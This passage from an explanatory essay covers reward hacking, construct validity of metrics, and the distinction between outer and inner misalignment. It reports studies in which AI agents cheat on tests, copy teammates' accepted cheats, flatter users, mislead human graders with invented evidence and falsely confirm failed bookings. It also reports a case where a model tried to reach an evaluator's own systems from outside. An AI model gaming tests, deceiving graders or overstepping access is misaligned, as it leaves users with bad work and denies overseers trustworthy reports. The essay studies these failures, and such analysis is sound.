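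How often a model cheats can also depend heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent did. Even among those who saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

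The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A test that runs each agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often agents cheat in teams.

An agent's overall cheating rate also depends on how many of the tasks can be solved honestly. AISI's most extreme case came from a test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An agent that cheats on 2 percent of solvable tasks and 50 percent of impossible ones would have an overall rate of 6.8 percent if one task in ten were impossible, and 26 percent if half were.

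Testers also have to recognise cheating when it happens. Efroni (2026) says in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds exploits into an existing set of programming tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This removes most disputes about individual cases, but the count misses shortcuts that nobody planted, and an agent might be more or less likely to use a planted exploit than an unplanted one.

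A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It could cheat less because it expects someone to check, which would make the measured rate of cheating too low. It could also treat an obviously artificial task as a puzzle in which any solution is acceptable, which would make the rate too high. Researchers can't correct the rate without knowing which effect is larger. Records of real sessions avoid much of this problem, but it is harder to tell from them what the user would have allowed.

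Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That claim is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *why do models task game* found that models which cheat more often as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. It calls this weak evidence of a general tendency, because each developer's priorities could explain both behaviours.

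Even a perfectly measured cheating rate is only a proxy for how well an agent serves users, because an agent that gives up on every task never cheats, and neither does one that does honest but poor work. Suppose one agent cheats in 1 percent of runs and honestly completes 40 percent of its tasks, while another cheats in 8 percent and honestly completes 80 percent. The second is probably more useful for drafting code that someone will review, but the first may be safer for work that nobody can check. A published ranking of cheating rates doesn't show this tradeoff, and it gives developers a reason to optimise the rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a company can still try several versions of a model and release the one with the lowest detected cheating rate on its own, similar test.

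## High scores earned honestly that do not help users

An AI system can follow every rule, earn a high score and still be of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists should borrow this idea from the social sciences. People cannot observe health, teaching quality or helpfulness directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, and each inference rests on testable assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach think many harms from AI systems come from treating the measurement as if it were the concept.

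A measurement can be *reliable*, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result, without being valid. Testing on more tickets makes a help desk's score more reliable, but the score will still count abandoned problems as solved. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, likewise links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

### Health costs in place of health needs

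Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from past insurance claims. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. The data did not include race.

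The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The score predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

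This happened because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors as possible causes. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore have ranked Black patients too low. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

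They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
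| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When a model predicted illness instead of cost, the patients it ranked highest accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness, and the share of them who were Black nearly doubled. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same training method.

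The new target is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, but this may not be true.

This is a static error, because the gap between spending and need existed before anyone trained a model. Better training on the same target wouldn't remove it, and can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and examines which patient data such a tool should use. If people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than average but spend much less on care, telling the model where they live would improve its cost predictions but move them further down the list.

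### Testing whether a metric is valid

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity and treat each as a matter of degree, so the answers below are short judgements about the cost score rather than pass-or-fail results.

| Aspect | Question | The cost score as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more. |
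| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | Partly. It correlates with illness, but differently for Black and White patients. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other concepts? | No, it picks up unequal access to care. |
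| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it does not include? | Only partly. Equal scores go with unequal health. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the concept? | Doubtful, since it understates known racial gaps in health. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on extra care. |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost score, and that the real objection to it is ethical. Jacobs and Wallach use conventional tests and reach the opposite verdict. They disagree because they start from different concepts. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use, so a check against that concept would find little wrong. But a comparison with blood tests shows that it is a poor measure of need. A validity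 check is therefore useful only if someone first writes down what the score is supposed to represent.

A team can run most of these tests before anyone acts on the metric, so the tests work well for finding static error. Optimisation-induced divergence appears later, and only consequential validity directly concerns what happens once people rely on a measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that rates American teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. School districts used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A metric that passes all seven tests could fail several of them after a year of training on it.

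### How often benchmark designers check

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost all had a weakness in what they were meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring or the conclusions. About 78 percent came with a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and about 39 percent included material chosen because it was easy to obtain. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53 percent came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

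Test questions chosen for convenience can give misleading scores even if every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on those questions doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Scores can also understate what a model knows. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks by getting the format wrong.

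A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never showed that it was. The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them read (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the review doesn't cover benchmarks from the last two years. The review shows that designers often skipped the validity check, but measuring how far a particular score misleads requires comparing it with something closer to the outcome.

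### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It marks an AI model's solutions by running automatic tests. In the projects themselves, programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the shared code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with the maintainers' judgement.

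Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so their decisions were either noisy or stricter than the original ones. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

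After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or did not fix the problem. An AI system can produce such changes without cheating, because the tests don't check everything a maintainer has to deal with after merging.

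The gap doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the style problems. A rejected change may also save someone time, although METR found similar results when it counted any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

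Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests for one specific fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers would have accepted a failed solution for only 1 of the 27 problems they checked.

Part of the gap is constant, because these tests never measured readability. It is much less clear whether optimisation has widened the gap. Across the five models, test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Code quality also improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers had gained test passes by sacrificing quality. An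 earlier METR comparison can't show whether the gap has grown, because it involved one model, 18 much larger tasks and METR's own reviewers. The newest model in the later study came out in 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

### Whether the work gets done sooner

A merged change is also a proxy. Developers want, among other things, to finish their work sooner, and METR tested whether AI helped them do so in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer), although the developers thought it had made them faster. Leading models could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

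A second trial did not reproduce that slowdown (METR, 2026). It began in August 2025, used newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new participants.

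METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to measure how long tasks took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much more.

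The trial became a worse measure of productivity partly because the tools became more useful, and the people and tasks with the most to gain from them dropped out. This differs from a Goodhart effect because nobody was optimising the trial's result.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

The developers' mistaken impression of their own speed is a problem for anyone who trains AI on approval. In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

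The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

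Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to release the model based on the evaluations and the user trial.

The user trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time, so it was less independent than it looked. In discussing convergent validity, Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures gives false security if nobody has properly validated the second one. Asking users a week later whether the advice had helped would have been a better but slower check.

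Users already liked agreement before the update, and there was already some risk of flattery, which OpenAI had discussed. Training then made the flattery noticeably worse, so this is also a case of optimisation-induced divergence. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its early assessment doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

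A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave people a few minutes each to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models no better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

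Because the researchers compared models before and after training, the increase is clearly an effect of optimisation. People with an hour to check each answer would catch more errors than people working under the study's time limit, so the result applies best to settings where users are in a hurry or can't check for themselves.

Replacing the people with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to grade simulated customer-service agents. An agent could politely confirm a booking that had failed, and a judge that read only the conversation might pass it. The judge's rate of such false passes was 17.3 percent with standard criteria and 11.5 percent with criteria developed from examples with known outcomes. The difference was only three conversations,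 so it is weak evidence for the new method. The researchers sensibly checked the judge against the booking database.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each person will click, share or linger on, and rarely ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this works on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

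Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

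The chronological feed serves as a reference, much like the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. By users' own account, ranking by engagement made the political part of the feed worse than the chronological feed and the whole feed very slightly better. This supports a complaint about political content far more than a claim that engagement ranking harms users in general. Because the audit compared ranked and unranked feeds for the same people, the political shortfall is an effect of optimisation. The audit doesn't show whether optimising engagement harder would increase that shortfall.

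Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore give them a more one-sided view of politics. However, the feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform choosing from millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

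### Do people's choices show what they value?

An economist might object that the survey is the faulty measure. People say they want serious journalism and then read gossip. Answering a survey takes little effort, so how people choose to spend their time is better evidence of what they value. Twitter users could also switch to the chronological feed if they preferred it. On this view, a company that overrides its users' behaviour because of a survey is paternalistic.

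The objection has some force, since survey answers can reflect how people would like to see themselves. But it assumes that each choice reveals a single, consistent set of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users with conflicting preferences, in whom an impulsive system keeps scrolling while a reflective one would rather stop. Suppose someone opens an app for ten minutes of news from friends and stays for forty. They may have enjoyed the extra half hour, or they may have found it hard to stop and regretted it. Time spent is the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained on it will favour whatever produces the longer visit.

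Under the model, some choices can still be useful evidence of what people want. Deciding to install an app, follow an account or come back after a month away usually involves more reflection than watching the next video. Milli and colleagues mention research that uses people's returns to a platform to estimate whether they found it worthwhile, though people can also return out of habit. Chatbot users may lack information rather than self-control. Someone can think carefully before rating medical advice and still not know that it is wrong.

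Clicks and surveys are both proxies for what people want. A company can reasonably rely on them when they agree, but when they disagree, as they did about political tweets, collecting more clicks and survey responses won't settle which is right.

### Systems that change what people want

The system may also change the person's preferences, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose a listener would get 6 units of value from an hour of jazz and 4 from an hour of pop. After a music app plays catchy pop for a year, the listener values pop at 9 and jazz at 2. Switching from jazz to pop has raised the value of each hour from 2 to 9 by the new preferences, but lowered it from 6 to 4 by the old ones. We can't determine from the listening data which verdict is correct.

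Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, what a person wants depends on their current state, which the AI system's actions can change. If a developer wrongly treats preferences as fixed, training may reward the system for making people easier to satisfy. Optimisation then causes an unusual kind of divergence, because it changes what people want to fit the proxy. The final satisfaction scores could be entirely accurate, but the person, as they were when they started using the system, might still object to what it had done.

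Judging everything by the preferences people had at the start would condemn a music teacher whose pupil begins by hating practice and ends up loving it. Judging by the final preferences would approve of the teacher, but also of any manipulation that succeeded. Letting a system act only when both the earlier and the later person would approve is safer, but would rule out a lot of ordinary education. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

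Another proposal is to make systems plan over shorter periods. This can help, because a system that optimises only the next session gains nothing from changing what someone will like next year. But a system can still change people's tastes without planning to, and short-term planning can miss benefits that take a long time to arrive.

When someone's preferences change, how they changed seems to matter more than whether we judge the result by the old preferences or the new ones. The pupil, or a parent, usually knows what lessons are for and can stop them, but the listener never agreed to a year of pop. Such consent is also imperfect evidence, because people can't fully foresee what they will come to value, and it doesn't settle whose objective should count when users and developers disagree.

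The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking influences which accounts people follow, so even their chronological feed partly reflected the algorithm's past rankings. But they also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on users' political polarisation. Those experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not measure what happens when a ranking algorithm changes what people across the platform write.

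## Whether the divergence is the same as outer misalignment

The failures described so far look like outer misalignment, and there is a short argument that they are the same thing:

1. A system is outer misaligned when its training objective fails to capture what people want.
2. A proxy diverges from the human objective when a metric fails to capture what people want.
3. So proxy divergence is outer misalignment.

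The first premise matches how researchers usually speak. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that outer alignment is the problem of aligning human goals with the loss function. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives "reward misspecification" as another name for an outer alignment failure.

Goal misspecification means the same as outer misalignment when the faulty objective is the one used to train the system. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a mistake that fits both terms. Rewards often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it, as when a help desk rewards closed tickets alongside solved problems. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment. But people also give objectives to systems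 that are already trained. A manager who tells a well-trained agent to close as many tickets as possible has misspecified its goal without changing its training objective.

The argument is incomplete because it works only if the metric is the training objective, "fails to capture" means the same thing in both premises, and both premises are about the same people.

### Metrics that nobody trains on

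Suppose the help-desk company pays staff to check whether the assistant solved each problem and trains it only on their verdicts, but then releases whichever version closes the most tickets. The company may still choose a bad version. The literal definition of outer misalignment doesn't cover this case, because the training objective is sound.

A metric can shape AI systems without being used in training if developers use it to choose which systems to keep. User ratings shaped the training of the flattering update to GPT-4o, and a user trial also helped persuade OpenAI to release it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, showed that users kept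 coming back.

Selection and training can still have very different effects. Matt MacDermott gives an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). Developers have a list of training ideas, but only 10 percent of the resulting models are aligned. They also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If they train models to pass the test, a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays at about 10 percent. If they instead save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, the chance is 50 percent, because 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones would pass out of every 100.

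The test stays informative if developers pick ideas at random, because nothing then pushes misaligned models towards passing it. Real developers look at which ideas scored well and try similar ones. MacDermott accepts that this can lead to overfitting, but considers it a much smaller problem than training on the test. How much smaller depends on what developers learn from each failure. If what they learn raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10 to 40 percent, a passing model has only a 20 percent chance of being aligned. If misaligned models come to pass as often as aligned ones, that chance falls back to 10 percent, and selection is then as damaging as training on the test.

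The distinction between the two is also less clear than the example suggests. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment.

So repeated selection can turn a metric into something close to a training signal, depending on how much developers use past scores to decide what to build next. Picking once among five finished versions is weak optimisation, about 0.8 nats by the best-of-n formula. A year of A/B tests, each starting from the last winner, could be much stronger. But even then, a company that already trains on real solutions would need a better way to choose between versions, because a better reward would not help.

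### The best possible policy and the one training reaches

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger tests for outer alignment by asking whether we would like a model that was actually trying to optimise the training objective. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, also by Hubinger (2020), gives a more exact definition. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is *intent aligned*. "Perfect training and infinite data" means that the model does as well as possible on everything it ever encounters. An agent is intent aligned if it would do nothing we would judge bad or dangerous when pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes.

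The word "every" makes this requirement strict. If a reward does not depend on accuracy, as with the legal questions, accurate and inaccurate models may tie for the highest score. The objective fails the requirement if even one of those models is bad.

In other respects, Hubinger's definition is more lenient than the usual ideas of divergence. For instance, it excludes Goodhart effects caused by luck, because with infinite data the winner among the 1,000 assistants would have a score equal to its skill.

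The definition also doesn't cover what happens before training reaches the optimum. The earlier proxy ranked three answers correctly but scored a gamble between the bad and the excellent answer above a reliably decent one. The best policy under this proxy gives the excellent answer every time, which is also best for users, so the proxy is outer aligned. But an assistant that can't yet do this may switch from the decent answer to the gamble, and a company that stopped training at that point would have made its assistant worse.

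An objective can also fail the test and still be useful. On the content platform that optimised only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose at first but ended below where it started. If we judge the loss of all diversity and community well-being to be bad, the objective is outer misaligned, yet optimising it moderately would have made people better off. Alex Turner goes further and rejects the strategy of capturing "what we want" in a loss function and then getting an AI system to care only about that function. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his essay as arguing that each step of the strategy contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If Turner is right, a developer can reasonably train on an objective that would be terrible to maximise.

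Finally, an objective either is or isn't outer aligned, whereas divergence comes in degrees. Suppose the best policy for a help desk's proxy solves 65 problems in 100, when another policy could solve 80. The proxy leaves 15 more problems unsolved, but few people would call such a help desk dangerous. Whether it is "bad" is a matter of judgement, and Hubinger's definition gives no threshold.

### Whose intentions count

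If the help-desk company mainly wants to cut support costs and trains the assistant on an accurate measure of savings, the training objective matches what the company wants, but customers may still be worse off.

*A misalignment taxonomy* (2026) puts such cases in their own category. It describes two kinds of outer misalignment. *Capabilities-based* misalignment occurs when training that rewards only ability, such as getting the right answer to a programming problem, overrides the training meant to make the model behave well. *Volition-based* misalignment occurs when the training for good behaviour doesn't reward exactly what the developers intended, perhaps because the graders lack time or knowledge, or don't represent the population they stand for. A help desk that rewards high ratings from customers who haven't yet tried the fix seems closest to the volition-based kind.

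In both kinds, the objective doesn't match the developers' intention. The taxonomy uses the term *human misalignment* for cases where the intention itself is wrong, for example because it is morally mistaken or because people had no democratic say in it. According to the taxonomy, some researchers include this in outer misalignment.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) gives a political reason for keeping the divergence separate from outer misalignment. When people say that AI should follow human objectives, Acemoglu asks, "*Which* humans? *Whose* objectives?" The leaders of AI companies have quite different interests from American workers or people in developing countries. Aligning AI with society and preventing a rogue superintelligence both matter, but they call for different responses.

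Acemoglu also blames cheating, overconfidence and flattery on training that relentlessly optimises for user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, and recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game. Such metrics might well reduce cheating, but they wouldn't determine whose objectives the system serves. If nobody could game the help desk's measure of savings, the company would get more of what it wants, but its customers might get even less help.

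The same number can be a good metric for one group and a poor one for another. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of the product's success. Return visits are a good measure of business growth but a poor measure of benefit to users, because someone who has become dependent on the chatbot raises the return rate as much as someone it helps. The newspaper also identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though that count can't show how much the choice of metric contributed.

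### What a broader definition would cost

One can still equate the divergence with outer misalignment by widening the definition of outer misalignment. A system would then be outer misaligned whenever something its developers optimise, through training or selection and to the degree they actually optimise it, leads away from what the affected people want. This would include misleading dashboards, half-finished training and neglected customers. The wider definition has a substantive basis, because a customer whose problem remains unsolved has no reason to care whether the fault lies in a reward or a dashboard, and harm doesn't become acceptable because a developer intended it.

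But then the conclusion is true by definition, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Engineers can correct a reward for closing tickets, and managers can stop choosing versions by a misleading count. Neither change will help if the company doesn't want to spend money on solving its customers' problems, in which case the customers may need a competitor or a regulator.

A broad definition also makes it harder to separate outer from inner misalignment. In the discussion under *A misalignment taxonomy*, one participant observes that any failure to generalise can be described as a failure to specify. The assistant that learned to offer everyone a password reset would count as a specification failure, because the company could have specified a more varied set of training tickets.

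*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, uses a broader definition still, in which a system is misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. If a company wants savings and its customers want solutions that cost money, any assistant will go against what one of them wants. The definition also includes a chatbot that misses the context and advises someone to walk to a car wash, though there may be no faulty metric in that case.

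Hubinger has moved towards a narrower use of "outer alignment". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, describes it as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. This is hard because people can no longer tell whether something went wrong by reading a record of what the system did. Hubinger thought at the time that AI had not really reached this point, and that developers had met only the easy version of the problem. By that standard, the boat in the lagoon and the flattering chatbot are easy cases, because anyone who watched the boat or read the conversations could see the fault.

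### The support assistant in Ngo's framings

Ngo offers several ways to distinguish outer from inner misalignment, the simplest of which is based on behaviour. Developers train a system until it gets high reward, then test it somewhere new without further training. If it behaves incompetently, its abilities have failed to generalise. If it behaves competently but undesirably, they check how much reward the original reward function would give that behaviour. High reward indicates outer misalignment, and low reward indicates inner misalignment.

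The assistant that closes 90 tickets and solves 50 problems would get high reward on new tickets too, so it is outer misaligned. An assistant that was rewarded for real solutions but now sends password resets to people with billing problems would get low reward and is inner misaligned.

The distinction between outer and inner misalignment becomes less clear when the new setting is very different. Suppose the company moves its ticket-closing assistant from live chat to email, where the software automatically closes any ticket after a week of silence. The assistant sends vague replies and most customers give up. The assistant is outer misaligned if automatic closures count towards the original reward, but inner misaligned if only the closures it makes itself count, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases. Ngo recognises this problem, noting that there may be many reasonable ways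 to extend a reward to a new environment.

Classifying failures by their main cause avoids this problem. A failure is outer misalignment if the main cause was incorrect rewards during training, and inner misalignment if it was the system's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others. Both always play a part, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. The company could have checked a sample of closed tickets and withdrawn the reward for unsolved problems. If that would have stopped the vague emails, they are a case of outer misalignment, however anyone counts automatic closures. The assistant that offers password resets received only correct rewards, so its failure came from how it generalised from a narrow set of tickets.

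The line between inner and outer misalignment moves as developers get better at assigning rewards. A failure that no available reward could have prevented this year may be easy to prevent next year, and would then count as outer misalignment. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an obscure inner failure into a visible error in the rewards is a step towards fixing it. For systems that keep learning after release, Ngo would also call a failure outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe.

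Neither framing easily accommodates tampering. If the assistant could edit the company's database and mark every ticket as closed, its recorded reward would be very high, while an accurate count would be low. Ngo puts such cases in a separate category, but they are still clear examples of a proxy diverging from its goal.

Ngo prefers to frame misalignment in terms of a system's cognition, meaning what it is trying to achieve. A system is misaligned if the things it values for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, and a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. The support assistant may have learned only a habit of sending help articles. It would then not be misaligned, although 40 of every 100 customers would still have a closed ticket and an unsolved problem. Ngo chose this framing with more goal-directed future systems in mind, and it is a poor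 way to decide whether optimising a metric helps people today.

### How the definitions classify four cases

The table applies four of the definitions to variations on the help desk. "Ordinary usage" compares the training objective with what the developer intended.

| Case | Ordinary usage | Hubinger's definition | Ngo, by behaviour | Ngo, by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains on closed tickets, and problems go unsolved | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer |
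| It trains on real solutions but picks a version that closes tickets without solving problems | Not outer | Not outer | Inner | Not outer |
| Its proxy is right about the best policy but favours a gamble on the way there | Outer | Not outer | Outer | Outer |
| It trains on savings, as it intends, and customers lose out | Not outer | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |

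In the second row, the chosen version is inner misaligned when judged by behaviour, because it would get little reward for real solutions. Yet customers have that version instead of a better one because the company used the wrong number to select it. A team that relied on the label might spend months changing how the model generalises when it could have released a different version.

Ordinary usage is the most practical of these definitions because it identifies the training objective as the thing to correct. Under it, outer misalignment is the part of proxy divergence where a training signal ranks policies differently from how its developers intended. The original help desk, the boat race and the legal model are all examples, which helps explain why people treat the two terms as synonyms. But a developer whose reward perfectly expressed its intentions would still have to choose between versions,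 and could still intend something that harms its users.

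## How it differs from inner misalignment

The help desk that rewarded only solved problems had a sound metric, but its assistant still learned to offer everyone a password reset. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They wanted to distinguish the purpose a system is trained for from the goal, if any, that it pursues.

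### Objectives that a model learns

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't searching for ways to do so. A designer did the searching and chose its shape. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. Training itself is an optimiser, and they call the training objective the *base objective*. The resulting model may be more like the bottle cap, with habits that happen to score well. But training could also produce a model that does its own searching, and such a model would need an objective to search with. This is its *learned objective*. (The paper's word is "mesa-objective", from the Greek for "below".)

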